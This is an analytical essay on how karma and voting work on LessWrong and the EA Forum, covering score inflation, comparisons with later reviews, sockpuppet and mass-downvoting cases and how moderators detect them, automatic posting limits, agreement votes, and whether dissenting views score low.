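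The EA Forum responded by reducing the karma it used to rank community posts. At first it subtracted 25 points from each post. In 2022 it switched to a 25% reduction for existing users who hadn't changed their settings, and a 50% reduction for new accounts and logged-out visitors. A 25% reduction takes 75 points off a post with 300 karma, instead of 25. With the Hacker News exponent, a 50% reduction would make a post that normally lasted 24 hours drop off after about 17.

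This changes where a post appears but not how much karma its author earns. Writing about the community therefore remains an efficient way to gain voting strength, which the author can use on technical posts. One forum member suggested reducing the karma earned on community topics, though disputes over whether a post counts as one would then matter more.

Others wanted to look at the share of voters who approve, pointing out that 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes give the same score as 20 upvotes and no downvotes. Dividing a post's karma by its number of viewers would be another way to help specialist work. Quality News, a project to improve Hacker News's ranking, proposes a more careful version that measures how much more or less likely people are to upvote a story than an average one, after adjusting for submission time, site traffic and any snowballing.

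Such measures would be fairer to specialist posts when everyone votes honestly, but easier to manipulate. If 40 people view a post and 4 upvote it, four fake upvotes double its approval rate from 10% to 20%. On a post with 2,000 views and 200 upvotes, the same four would raise the rate only from 10% to 10.2%. A site could reduce this risk by assuming an average approval rate until a post had many views, but good specialist posts would then wait longer for recognition.

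### Karma inflation

Karma scores from different years aren't directly comparable. One analysis of about 5,000 EA Forum posts found that average karma rose steadily from 2014 and levelled off in roughly the two years before March 2021. Part of the rise came from more readers, and part probably from the introduction of weighted and strong votes in late 2018. The forum apparently never reweighted older votes, so many old comments still have exactly as much karma as votes (13 of each, for example).

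In *Sort forum posts by*, an EA Forum user pointed out that sorting by karma favours recent posts over older ones of similar quality, and suggested a separate way to sort old, popular posts that would adjust for how active the forum was each month. The analysis of 5,000 posts made this adjustment by dividing each post's karma by the average for the month it was published, which put a post from 2014 first.

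Dividing by the monthly average sometimes overcorrects, because people keep voting on old posts. One author recalled a 2015 post that stayed at about 10 karma for most of its life and later rose to 59, probably because people kept linking to it. The adjustment treats all 59 points as if they were earned in 2015, when the forum was quieter, although most of the votes came later and some carried extra weight.

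Inflation also weakens any rule that uses a fixed amount of karma. If the average post earned 14 points instead of 28, reaching 1,000 karma would take twice as many posts. Inflation also makes it easier for a post to reach the EA Forum's 100-karma bar for being featured. Fixed penalties have less effect too, and the forum's staff gave inflation as a reason for changing their deduction for community posts from a fixed amount to a percentage.

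### Later verdicts on LessWrong

In LessWrong's annual Review, members look back at posts from an earlier year and vote on which were most valuable. The Review uses quadratic voting, so each further vote for the same post uses more of a voter's points. In the first Review, only people with at least 1,000 karma could vote. The team later opened voting to others and published the results for both groups, which gives some evidence on whether high-karma users judge differently.

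In the second Review, the choice of electorate made no major difference to the top ten or to the top 40 or 50, from which the team chose posts for a book. In the third, the full electorate and voters with at least 1,000 karma put the same posts in the top ten, except that the posts in 10th and 11th place were swapped, but they clearly disagreed about first place. The full electorate chose microCOVID.org, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19. Voters with at least 1,000 karma chose a draft report on AI timelines, which was also the overwhelming favourite of Alignment Forum voters.

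The count of all voters included the high-karma users, so some of the agreement was inevitable. The results still count against the strongest claims about weighting votes by karma. If people with more karma were much better at recognising good work, their top ten should have differed more from the overall one. They did have a stronger interest in AI, so someone looking for alignment research would probably prefer their ranking, but could get much the same benefit by asking people who work on alignment, whatever their karma.

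The two electorates might still differ on new posts. By the time of a Review, everyone has had at least a year to hear what others think of a post, and less experienced voters may have adopted the views of prominent members. Agreement in a Review therefore doesn't show that the two groups would have agreed in the first two hours, when the ranking formula gives their votes the most influence.

### The EA Forum's Decade Review

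The EA Forum's Decade Review, in which any user could rate older posts from −9 to +9, allows a more direct comparison of karma with later judgement. *Karma Police* compares the Review's top 150 posts with the forum's top 371 by inflation-adjusted karma. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The author considered this a passing grade.

More than half of the Review's top 150 posts were not among the 371 posts with the most karma. To calculate the correlation, the author gave each missing post a karma rank of 1,000, so over 75 posts share an invented rank. A different choice, such as 500 or 3,000, would have changed the result. The overlap between the two lists is easier to interpret. If karma were unrelated to the Review, and the forum had about 5,000 posts to choose from, only about 11 of the 150 would have appeared among the 371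 by chance. The actual number was below 75 but, given the correlation, presumably well above 11.

Even this comparison probably overstates how well early karma matches later judgement. High-karma posts had stayed visible for longer, so more people had read them and could rate them in the Review. Reviewers could also see the old scores. And some of the karma came from people who returned to a post after it had become influential, so it wasn't purely an early judgement.

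LessWrong's recommendations bring old posts back to readers but may do little to correct their early scores. The team reported in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* that people seem to vote much less on older posts. A neglected post could therefore gain readers years later and still have a low score.

The posts that karma missed are more informative than the ones it caught, because all the biases described above make the two rankings more alike. Someone who had read every post down to 371st place by karma would still have missed most of what members later rated highest. Some of those misses may be errors in the Review, since there was too much for anyone to read it all and several influential EA books and podcasts were absent from the results. But it's hard to attribute more than half of the top-rated posts to such errors.

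*Karma Police* tried to estimate the cost of misranking in dollars by multiplying guesses about how many people might write useful criticism, how likely they were to write it in time and how much money it could redirect. The model gave a median benefit from better ranking of about $9 million a year, with a 90% range from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $250 million. A commenter found a problem in how the model handled the value of an article, and a corrected version gave a 50% chance of almost no benefit. The dollar figure is too uncertain to be much use.

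Comparing karma with the Review also can't detect mistakes that the community makes consistently. If forum members undervalue a line of research when it appears and still undervalue it five years later, the two rankings will agree. Citations by academics who don't read the forums would be a more independent measure, though they would favour formal papers and established topics. Blind ratings by experts would be better, especially if half of the rated posts had low karma, because the missed work would be among those posts.

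## Sockpuppets, mass downvoting and voting rings on the forums

LessWrong and the EA Forum have both caught people voting for reasons that had little to do with the writing. The smallest known case involved twelve double votes in one day. In the largest cleanup, a developer reversed the votes of more than 500 accounts.

### The 2014 ban on LessWrong

LessWrong users had complained of mass downvoting since at least January 2012, and an early attempt to find the culprit had failed. In June 2014, one target asked the company that maintained the site's software to investigate. A developer searched the vote records and found that a single account had downvoted over half of the target's comments, hundreds in all.

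A volunteer moderator then went back through earlier complaints and asked the developer for reports on the users who had made them. The same account was by far the biggest downvoter of six other users, and an eighth target came forward during the discussion. In one case the account had cast 26 times as many downvotes as the next-biggest downvoter.

Other reports were harder to judge. One user's ten most hostile voters had net downvote totals of 150, 74, 55, 36, 32, 31, 28, 20, 19 and 17. The top total is only about twice the second and about a third of the sum. The moderator suspected the first voter, and perhaps the second, who also had a high count against someone else. But the first voter might have read a lot of comments they honestly disliked, so the moderator left the votes alone. Downvote totals can't settle such a case because they don't show how many of the user's comments the voter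 read without downvoting.

The moderator also looked into a user whose karma had fallen from over 1,200 to −80 within a few days. Another account had cast a net 1,625 downvotes against this user. The moderator knew of no other targets, and the victim didn't want anyone banned, so the account's owner got a warning and later apologised.

The main offender admitted everything when asked. They thought the karma system was failing to keep out weak material, and said they were "weeding" out users who weren't rational enough. The moderator replied that no single user could make that decision for the community, and permanently banned the account in July 2014. The software stopped banned users from posting but still let them vote, and targets reported still losing points. The developers had fixed this by 24 July.

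Some users objected to the ban, including people who had lost points to the offender's downvotes. No written rule mentioned mass downvoting, and the moderator had relied on a harassment clause whose only example was following someone around with insulting comments. The objectors would have removed the offender's ability to vote but let them keep commenting, since many of their comments were good. LessWrong's moderators can now stop a user from voting without stopping them from commenting.

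Mass downvoting seems to have driven some people away. One target said watching their karma fall made them visit, read and especially post less, though they weren't sure it was the only cause. Another had mostly moved to Facebook and didn't plan to return, partly for other reasons. New users were in the worst position because they couldn't tell one hostile person from a hostile community. A vote on an article counted for ten points at the time, so one person could take 50 points from a newcomer who had written 30 comments and two articles.

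The damage was also hard to undo. The developer offered to run a script that would upvote everything the offender had downvoted. One target pointed out that this would restore the karma total but not the percentage of positive votes, which the site also displayed. Restoring both would require deleting the false votes. For example, someone whose 1,600 comments have received 2,400 honest upvotes and 400 honest downvotes has 2,000 karma, and 86% of their votes are positive. If one person then downvotes all 1,600 comments, those figures fall to 400 and 55%. Adding 1,600 upvotes brings the karma back to 2,000 but raises the percentage only to 67% (4,000 of 6,000 votes).

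### Extra accounts and a wider attack

After the ban, one LessWrong user predicted that new accounts wouldn't help the offender much, because regular commenters have recognisable interests and writing styles. Moderators identified several of the accounts the offender returned with, and banned two more of them about two years later. However, moderators can't use writing style to identify an account that only votes.

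At that time, anyone could upvote on LessWrong, but a user's karma limited how many downvotes they could cast, so the offender used the extra accounts mainly to upvote their own writing. One frequent target noticed that victims' comments rarely had more than one suspicious downvote. Another user said that many comments had about half a dozen suspicious upvotes. By one estimate, one of the offender's posts ended up at around +20 even though more than 20 people tried to vote it down.

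By August 2016 the downvotes were coming in blocks. In *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin?*, a post named after a discussion site that had declined, Dentin (2016) described logging in to find a karma total of −15. Dentin had commented in a thread started by one of the offender's favourite targets, and four comments there stood at −10 each. Dentin estimated a 50% chance of giving up on the site's discussions by the end of the year if nobody fixed the problem.

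Several people who replied to Dentin wanted to switch off downvoting, at least for a while, since the site had become too quiet to need it. Others preferred to limit how many downvotes an account could cast. One commenter objected that the real problem was the fake accounts, and that a limit per account would just lead the attacker to create more of them. This commenter suggested a hidden list of trusted voters. Everyone's votes would still count equally, but the software would alert moderators if, for example, 9 of 10 trusted voters upvoted a comment while 30 of 40 others downvoted it.

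This is better than a blanket restriction on new voters because it doesn't affect honest newcomers until an alarm goes off. But the alarm would also go off if a group of outside researchers arrived and sincerely disagreed with the regulars, so a moderator would still have to check whether the 30 voters were separate people.

After the site's relaunch, a developer searched the old database for spammers and trolls and reversed more than 15,000 votes by over 500 accounts, about as many votes as the whole site had received in March of that year. The developer had looked for patterns in how people created the accounts, many of which used the same disposable email service. A member of the team later said that the old site had essentially no protection against someone automatically creating thousands of accounts. Until the cleanup, the false votes counted toward authors' karma.

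### Double voting on the EA Forum

The EA Forum lets people have several accounts, for example to express a controversial opinion under a pseudonym. Its rules forbid using two of them to vote on the same post or comment, or to make the same argument as if two people held it. Moderators have announced bans in at least these cases:

| What the user did | Length of ban |
|---|---|
| Used eight accounts to downvote posts and comments from one organisation and upvote criticism of it | Indefinite |
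| Voted twice on the same item more than 200 times, sometimes on their own comments | 6 months |
| Downvoted one post with several throwaway accounts | 6 months |
| Voted on and reacted to their own post with four extra accounts | 6 months |
| Voted twice on 13 items and posed as two people in a thread | 2 months |
| Voted twice on 12 items in one day | 1 month |

The case with four extra accounts appears to be the most recent. It was near the top of the EA Forum's *Moderator Comments*, a running list of moderators' decisions, in October 2026. The moderators said they had "strong reason to believe" that one person controlled the accounts, but didn't give the reason.

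Other users may have little to notice about accounts like these eight. One had a username that mocked a living person, which would normally have brought a complaint, but the account had never posted anything, so the moderators learned of it only when they investigated the votes. If all eight accounts had been new, their strong votes together would have changed a score by only 8 points.

The user with thirteen double votes received a longer ban than the user with twelve because they had deliberately upvoted their own writing in two cases and had commented as two different people in one thread. Most of the thirteen double votes were far apart in time and probably accidental, as can happen when someone forgets which account they used before. The comment in that thread was seven months old before anyone reported it.

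The throwaway accounts did the most visible damage, because their downvotes quickly removed a new post from the front page. The moderators later republished the post, which helped more than correcting its score would have. If posts sink as they do on Hacker News (*a* = 2.25 and *b* = 2 hours in the ranking formula), a 48-hour-old post needs (50 / 4)^2.25, or about 294, times as much karma as a 2-hour-old one to rank equally. Removing the false votes after two days would have restored the author's karma, but few more readers would have seen the post.

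### Real people voting together

In *Please don't vote brigade*, the EA Forum's moderators describe two situations they occasionally see. Someone shares their organisation's new post and asks coworkers and friends to upvote it, or someone dislikes a comment and encourages a group to downvote it. The moderators allow people to share a post and say what they like about it. Adding "upvote it if you like it" is borderline, particularly when a manager says it to staff. Asking people to downvote criticism of one's own work is against the rules, even if the request is polite. Asking during a call is even worse, because the person asking can easily check whether the others have complied.

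Several readers recognised themselves or their colleagues. One admitted to recently upvoting a post more to support friends than for its quality. Another had seen people ask for upvotes on Slack a couple of times but said nothing, because the people asking seemed well-meaning and were probably nervous about posting. These admissions suggest that friendly vote-gathering is more common than the list of bans indicates.

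Votes from colleagues could easily matter for research. If fifteen colleagues at an AI safety organisation each give a new post a normal vote worth 1 or 2 points in its first hours, it gains 15 to 30 points. The average LessWrong post ends up with about 28.

Hostile brigades are also difficult to confirm from outside. *Ben Stewart's quick takes* reported one during an EA Forum argument about Manifest, a conference for people interested in forecasting. Stewart wrote that votes on progressive comments had gone both ways until a wave of downvotes took 30 to 40 karma off them, and later clarified that the figure meant points rather than people. Either five users with strong votes worth 8 points each or forty new accounts could have caused a swing of that size.

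In another EA Forum thread, users noticed that the score of a controversial post had fallen from around 20. They suggested that a few strong votes could have caused the drop, that readers in another time zone might have disagreed with the first readers, or that someone might have shared the post in a chat group without asking for votes. One user searched for pages linking to the post and found none, but the search tool didn't seem to cover private chats or the large social networks. The moderators could have learned more by checking when the votes arrived and whether the voters ever took part in anything else.

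### A dollar a point

On 1 April 2022, LessWrong announced that it was replacing karma on new writing with "Good Heart Tokens", worth one US dollar each. The name is a pun on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Many readers thought the announcement was a joke, but the next day the team confirmed that it would pay and extended the offer to 7 April.

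Three users formed a voting ring on the first day. The moderators noticed suspicious voting and posting, confiscated the ring's tokens and fined each member another 1,000, about five times what the highest earner had made. One member appealed, arguing in the style of a defence lawyer that nobody could ever work off such a fine. The moderators then recalculated two of the balances from the members' top-level posts, minus a penalty of 50, which left one member with 114 tokens and the other with −22. It's hard to draw conclusions about LessWrong's defences from this, because the ring seems to have been partly a joke and the moderators had good reason to be watching closely.

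The legal ways of earning tokens are more informative. One of the top five earners explained their method in *How I Got So Much GHT*. They spent an hour or two on each post, wrote about things they already knew well, such as software engineering, and avoided controversy. They also avoided AI safety, expecting a specialist subject to earn fewer votes. They concentrated on posts, since the team had first announced that a vote on a post would earn four times as much as a vote on a comment. (It later settled on three times.)

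None of this broke the rules, and readers evidently enjoyed the posts. But it is more worrying than the voting ring for anyone hoping karma will surface good alignment research, because moderators can cancel a ring's votes but can't recover a technical post that someone decided not to write.

Some other users finished drafts they had left unfinished for months. Others felt less like commenting, because they didn't want to look greedy or because a downvote now seemed to take money from somebody. The team expected that paying for karma over months or years would harm the site by attracting writers and voters with different motives, but a single week among established users couldn't test that.

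### How moderators trace false votes

An investigation usually starts with an unusual pattern or a complaint. To find mass downvoting, a program can count how often each voter has downvoted each author and flag totals far above the rest. The EA Forum appears to do something like this automatically. One user reported being warned that they had voted on another person's comments worryingly often. The user thought the warning might be a false alarm, since they had been reading through that person's comments to understand their thinking and had judged each one separately.

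Timing can help separate mass downvoting from honest disagreement. The EA Forum's moderators warn that they may ban users who downvote someone's posts faster than anyone could read them. A hundred downvotes in five minutes are hard to explain innocently, but a reader who often disagrees with an author might cast a hundred over three years.

Finding double votes requires comparing accounts. Suppose two accounts have voted on *n*₁ and *n*₂ of the *N* posts and comments on a site. If they chose what to vote on at random and independently, the expected number of items in common would be

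*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *N*.

If two strangers each voted on 100 of 1,000 items at random, they would have about 10 items in common. The real number would be higher, because people tend to vote on the same popular posts. Twelve shared votes are therefore very weak evidence that one person controls both accounts, unless something else links them.

One such link is the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. The EA Forum's guide says that moderators can get the address someone posted from, a user's voting history, and the names of everyone who voted on an item. But people in the same household or office may share an address. Two alignment researchers who sit next to each other are also likely to read the same posts and often agree about them, so they could look a lot like one person with two accounts.

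Evidence about several accounts can be stronger together than separately. When a banned EA Forum user seemed to have returned under several names, the moderators were about 99% sure that at least one account was theirs, but less sure about any particular one. For example, if five accounts each had a 60% chance of belonging to the user, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one did would be

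1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99.

The evidence may justify a longer ban for the original user, but it leaves a 40% chance of error for each of the five suspected accounts. The moderators suspended those accounts and invited their owners to object.

Moderators can't open a user's voting history directly, so they ask one of the forum's engineers to search the database. The engineer usually shares the results without names, and the moderators decide whether to go further. If they do, a few of them learn who the user is and contact, warn or ban that person. Around 2023, a moderator estimated that the moderators looked into someone's votes at most once or twice a month on average.

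This arrangement also helps when moderators know the person involved, which is likely in a small community. Some moderators had conflicts of interest in the case with more than 200 double votes and in the one with twelve. The moderators who decided those cases saw only anonymised information. One commenter approved, but thought the moderators should learn the user's identity after deciding whether there had been a violation and before choosing the penalty.

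### Comparison with a study of 3,656 sockpuppets

The forums' cases are too few to support general conclusions about sockpuppets. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied many more, drawn from nine communities that included the comment sections of CNN, Breitbart and the sports site MLB. Disqus, which hosted the discussions, gave them records of 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts.

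Nobody had labelled the sockpuppets in advance, so the researchers had to find them. They first excluded the most-used 5% of IP addresses and the 5% of accounts with the most addresses, because these could have produced accidental matches. They then linked two accounts if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same address within 15 minutes of each other. This gave them 3,656 accounts in 1,623 groups, most of them pairs.

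Their definition of a sockpuppet is broader than the one used for the forums, because it includes any account whose owner also has another account. About 30% of the groups whose usernames they classified had nearly identical names, so the owners probably weren't trying to fool anyone. The rest had clearly different names, and other users reported their posts more often.

Pairs of sockpuppets voted on each other's posts 9.35 times on average, compared with 0.40 times for random pairs of ordinary users. The less active account did most of the voting, casting an average of 14.2 votes for the main account and receiving 4.5 in return. Almost all the votes between sockpuppets were positive (98.7%), but so were 95.2% of those between ordinary users. The number of votes between two accounts is therefore a much better sign of sockpuppetry than whether those votes are positive.

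The researchers also trained a program to recognise sockpuppets from how people posted, what they wrote and how others responded. Given one sockpuppet and one ordinary account with similar activity, it gave the sockpuppet the higher score 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did far better, at about 90%, at picking which of two pairs of accounts had a single owner, so once moderators have found one false account, the same owner's other accounts are much easier to find.

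The 90% figure may somewhat overstate how well the program works, because Kumar and colleagues identified the pairs partly by whether they posted in the same discussions, and the program could then use the number of exchanges both accounts joined. But the program's listed clues didn't include votes between the accounts, which a forum could add.

Even a good detection program would produce many false alarms if it checked every account. About one account in 800 in the study was an identified sockpuppet. At that rate, a forum with 80,000 accounts would have 100 sockpuppets. A test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of honest users would flag 90 sockpuppets and 7,990 honest accounts. It therefore makes sense to treat an automatic alert as a reason to look more closely, not as proof.

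The study also could not have found accounts that only voted, because it counted only accounts that had posted in at least three discussions. At least one of the eight accounts in the EA Forum dispute only voted, so the method would have missed its owner unless the other accounts revealed them.

### Secret thresholds and private votes

Neither forum publishes the exact patterns that trigger an investigation. An EA Forum moderator explained that the rules are deliberately vague because details would help people stay just below the limits. A user compared the rules with speed cameras, which can slow drivers down because drivers know about them. Publishing the thresholds works for people who would stop if they expected to be caught, but it mostly helps determined attackers avoid detection.

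But honest users can't see the threshold either. During the week of paid karma, LessWrong's team said it would check the votes for suspicious behaviour, which made one user consider leaving the site. This user often found good writing by going through the pages of people they'd had interesting conversations with. If one of those people did the same, the two users' votes might look like a trade. The team replied that it routinely monitors anonymised votes and only rarely checks a voter's identity, in which case one person looks and doesn't tell the others.

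Vote privacy protects people who want to downvote a colleague's weak paper or upvote criticism of their employer. If they feared moderators might reveal their votes, some would stop voting honestly, and the scores would become less useful even if nobody cheated. Both forums therefore have to investigate enough to deter abuse without making ordinary voters nervous.

Announcing a ban can also hurt someone's career more than the ban itself, because many EA Forum users post under their real names. In one discussion, a user argued that moderators should first tell people privately to stop, since most would. Others replied that everyone would then get one free offence, and that the public needed to know how moderators used their power. The moderators have been inconsistent about naming people. They named some users, named only a pseudonymous account in one case, and removed a name from an old announcement.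 They also withheld the identity of someone who buried a post with downvotes from throwaway accounts, because the rules at the time hadn't clearly warned that people could lose their anonymity because of how they voted.

The user who favoured private warnings also made the good point that moderators may punish self-voting so visibly because it is easy to catch, rather than because it does the most harm. People who downvote whatever they disagree with probably distort far more scores. Unlike that bad habit, though, upvoting oneself from a second account requires deliberate deception.

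### What the known cases leave out

The documented cases can't show how common false voting is, because they include only people who were caught. They probably also overrepresent hostile votes. Someone who loses hundreds of points overnight has a reason to complain. When five friends upvote one another, nobody loses points, and authors whose posts rank lower as a result are unlikely to know why.

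None of the announcements describes a campaign to promote or bury an alignment research agenda. When a motive is stated or apparent, it is usually politics, a personal dispute or self-promotion. This is mildly reassuring, but a careful campaign for a research agenda would look like a group of enthusiastic readers, and current checks are worst at detecting that kind of campaign.

The forums could roughly estimate how many offenders they miss by recording how they discover each case. Suppose automatic checks find 10 offenders in a year, user reports find 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The checks caught half of the offenders whom users reported. If they also caught half of the others, there were about 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 offenders in total, of whom 6 escaped both methods. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true number of offenders would probably be higher,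 since someone careful enough to avoid the automatic checks is also less likely to make other users suspicious.

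## Downvotes, posting limits and dissenting views

A view that most readers reject can end up with low scores even if every voter is honest and acts alone. Suppose 100 people read a discussion about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, will arrive. Eighty of them expect it soon and 20 don't. Everyone upvotes 30% of the comments they agree with and downvotes 10% of those they disagree with, and every vote is worth 1 point. A comment from the majority side then scores

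80 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.1 = 22,

and a comment from the minority side scores

20 × 0.3 − 80 × 0.1 = −2.

These readers upvote what they like three times as readily as they downvote what they don't. Even so, any view that fewer than a quarter of them share will get a negative score on average.

A low score moves a comment down the page and may cause the site to collapse it. It also lowers the author's karma, which can reduce the weight of their votes. If the low scores continue, LessWrong's software limits how often the author can post. A newcomer who wrote 20 comments in a month and got −2 for each would have −40 karma and could write only one comment a week.

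This example assumes that people vote according to whether they agree, which is disputed. If they downvote only bad arguments, a minority that argues well should receive few downvotes.

### LessWrong's posting limits

LessWrong introduced most of its automatic limits in 2023, after news coverage of AI had brought a surge of new users. Raemon, in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, describes how they work. Raemon, the team member who designed them, based the thresholds on moderators' experience of reviewing about 20 posts and comments a day from newer users. Most of the limits depend on recent karma, which is the net karma other people have given a user's last 20 posts and comments. Many also require a minimum number of distinct downvoters. These were the main limits in January 2025:

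| Trigger | Distinct downvoters | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | No minimum | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total karma of −1 or less | No minimum | 1 comment a day, 1 post every 2 weeks |
| Recent karma of 1 or less, total below 2,000 | No minimum | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma of −1 or less | 3 | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma of −5 or less | 4 | 1 comment a day |
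| Recent karma of −15 or less, total of 500 or less | 4 | 1 comment every 3 days |
| Recent karma of −15 or less | 4 | 1 post a week |
| Karma of −30 or less on recent items from the past month, total of −1 or less | 5 | 1 comment a week |
| Recent karma of −30 or less, total of −1 or less | 5 | 1 post every 2 weeks |
| Recent karma of −45 or less, total of −1 or less | 5 | 1 post every 3 weeks |
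| Recent karma of −60 or less, total of −1 or less | 5 | 1 post every 4 weeks |

A single post at −15 with four downvoters also limits its author to one post a week. Most of the recent-karma limits on comments don't apply under the user's own posts. The site's moderation page also lists the limits, and the threshold for the three-comments-a-day limit hadn't changed when a user quoted the page about a year later.

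The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one angry person or a small clique from silencing somebody. Raemon later admitted that it doesn't work well for people who write a lot, because they collect downvoters even when readers mostly like their comments. Suppose a frequent commenter's last 20 comments have 12 points in total, and four readers have each downvoted one of them. An opponent with 5,000 karma then strong-downvotes three of the comments, at 8 points each. The total falls to −12 and there are now five distinct downvoters, so the commenter can write only one comment a day, even though one person did most of the damage.

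Raemon suggested adding a separate button for voters who think someone should post less, and counting only the people who press it. A user who had complained about the limits replied that voters wouldn't look through a person's history before pressing the button. The user preferred replacing the 20-item window with one that covers a fixed number of past votes, such as 400, and gives older votes less weight.

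The team instead restricted the escalating limits to users with negative total karma. It wanted these limits to apply only where a moderator would otherwise have considered a temporary ban, and it had no measure of downvotes good enough to avoid false alarms. In the January 2025 list, only the four harshest limits based on recent karma require negative total karma. Under the milder ones, someone with 3,000 karma could still be limited to one comment a day.

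Newcomers have the least protection from posting limits. The limit for negative total karma has no minimum number of downvoters, so a single downvote on a first comment may be enough to trigger it. Raemon compared this limit to a spam filter that sometimes catches the wrong person, and apologised in advance to new users who were posting in good faith.

The 20-item window can also give a few comments too much influence. A commenter in the same discussion gave the example of someone who usually gets 2 points a comment and then takes an unpopular side in a big controversy. Eighteen ordinary comments would earn 36 points, so two comments averaging −19 would make recent karma negative. For people who comment rarely, the window covers a long period. One user hit the hourly limit, which is meant to calm heated exchanges, even though their last 20 comments went back months.

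Some users looked for ways around the limits, which can lead to dishonest upvotes. One advised writing comments that nobody would vote on, to push low-scoring ones out of the window used to calculate the limits. Another privately messaged a few people about their situation, and more than once someone upvoted that user's comments going back years. Raemon warned that this might count as voter fraud.

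Posting limits have advantages over bans. A limited user can still complain publicly, and moderators say they can reverse a limit without the bitter argument that tends to follow a ban. Before the limits existed, unclear cases piled up for months because a ban seemed too harsh, and moderators often did nothing. The automatic limits seem to the team to have had a fairly minor effect on the site, but it hasn't measured whether good writers enjoy the site more because of them. One team member believed that very few people hit the limits, but conceded that even rare penalties can discourage others from speaking.

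The EA Forum adopted the same limits, partly because more new users were posting weak AI-generated text. One member asked for a human check before the limits applied to anyone with a moderate amount of karma. The member argued that people with a good record are unlikely to start posting AI-generated spam, so when the software flags one of them, an unpopular opinion is a more likely cause. Such cases should also be rare enough for moderators to review. A human check seems a better safeguard than a count of downvoters, since a moderator can read the comments.

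### Agreement votes

Agreement votes let readers register disagreement with a comment's conclusion without downvoting it. In LessWrong's first tests, voters judged separately whether a comment contributed to the conversation and whether they agreed with its position, so they could upvote an interesting argument for a view they thought was wrong. The EA Forum added the same feature about two months after LessWrong introduced it across the site.

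Not everyone wanted to separate the two judgements. One LessWrong user thought agreement should affect a comment's ranking, because they would rather recommend a comment that was right. Another replied that a page with the audience's own beliefs at the top becomes an echo chamber more easily than one that rewards good reasoning. A third user predicted that the two scores would usually match, and offered to bet on it.

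EA Forum data from the feature's first year seem to support that prediction. *overall karma vs agreement karma* plots the two scores against each other and finds a strong relationship, with some outliers. Readers suggested several reasons. Voters may overrate comments they agree with, or true comments may tend to be both more useful and easier to agree with. In the second case, the scores should match to some extent even if everyone votes carefully.

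Differences in readership would also make karma and agreement scores rise together, even if no voter confused the two questions. Suppose 30% of each comment's readers upvote it and 20%, independently, mark it as right. A comment with 200 readers gets 60 points of karma and 40 of agreement, and one with 20 readers gets 6 and 4.

Comments that most readers disagree with would make a better test. If voters judge karma and agreement separately, a good dissenting comment should gain karma as more people read it, while its agreement score falls further. If they don't, both scores should fall. A comment with strong agreement but heavily negative karma prompted the EA Forum analysis. It is the opposite of a respected dissent, but it shows that some voters do separate the two, because they agreed with a comment they would rather not see.

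Users have mixed impressions of how well LessWrong voters separate karma from agreement. An EA Forum member thought that unpopular opinions on LessWrong often got many upvotes along with many disagreement votes, and suggested using the sites' data to check whether the two scores are less closely related there than on the EA Forum. But a LessWrong user who liked having separate votes wished people would take the distinction more seriously. Another believed that a negative agreement score on a factual claim led later voters to downvote it too. If so, agreement voting may cause some of the downvoting it was meant to prevent.

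Posts still have only one score, which has caused trouble on the EA Forum. A long and highly upvoted critique of EA reappeared there in shorter parts, as many readers had asked, and one part stood at −5 after 17 votes. One member argued that a score of +5 would have been enough to show that readers weren't impressed, whereas −5 looked like a punishment and would teach newcomers not to write anything the majority rejected. Another replied that a reader can find a post careful and detailed and still want to see fewer like it. Both accepted that a separate agreement vote on posts would help.

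### Why dissent might score low

LessWrong's moderators think that people who complain about downvotes usually misjudge the cause. In their experience, the comments in question tend to be badly argued, hard to read or rude, or to repeat points the site has discussed many times without answering the standard replies. Raemon's account of how people vote on LessWrong fits in a small grid:

| | Agrees with the site's consensus | Disagrees with it |
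|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Usually somewhat upvoted | Usually somewhat downvoted |
| High quality | Usually well upvoted | Usually heavily upvoted |

Raemon offers this as reassurance, but only the bottom row is reassuring. If two equally weak comments get opposite results because one disagrees with the consensus, as in the top row, then disagreement itself is penalised. Someone who writes mediocre comments in support of the consensus will gain karma and stronger votes, while an equally mediocre dissenter will run into the posting limits. Raemon accepts that it's fair to ask whether weak consensus comments deserve upvotes, but trusts the system to identify what there should be less of.

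Raemon names two posts as examples of well-received dissent. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Holden Karnofsky's critique of the organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, was for a long time the highest-scoring post on LessWrong. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is Paul Christiano's response to Yudkowsky's views on AI risk. These posts disprove the claim that LessWrong buries all criticism. But Karnofsky already ran a respected charity evaluator and Christiano was a leading alignment researcher, so readers had good reasons to take both seriously before reading their arguments. The examples therefore don't show how the same posts would have done if unknown writers had posted them.

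The complaints are also hard to interpret. One EA Forum member who doubts that AGI is near reports being downvoted for plainly correct statements, including standard definitions of machine learning terms. Another downvoted comment pointed out a methodological error that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, later acknowledged and corrected. The member also argued that anyone making the case against near-term AGI from a new pseudonymous account would get less karma for the same effort.

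Even if the sceptic's examples are accurate, readers may have downvoted for reasons other than disagreement, since a correct statement can still be rude or irrelevant. The sceptic admitted to sounding testy at times, though usually in reply to someone harsher. Another member thought that people downvote some of what they disagree with, especially when the writer seems to belong to a hostile group and makes arguments that others are tired of answering. On this account, readers respond to what they think the writer represents, which overlaps with disagreement but is distinct from it. The sceptic also reported that three of the five people they had argued with at length over two months had changed their minds significantly. Five cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that some of these arguments were received better by people who engaged with them than by people who only voted.

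One LessWrong user's record gives some evidence about how tone and disagreement affect votes. The user, whom the site had limited to one comment every three days, said that their best-scoring comments were criticisms with a little condescension. Someone else checked and found that the top three comments, at 15, 13 and 7 points, all objected to something, but so did several with negative scores, and the popular ones seemed no more condescending. So disagreeing with a comment or post is not enough to earn a low score, though that isn't the same as objecting to the community's shared beliefs. The user's lowest-scoring comment, at −9, included the word "doomers", which the user thought readers had taken as an insult. Voters may have disliked that comment's tone, its target or both.

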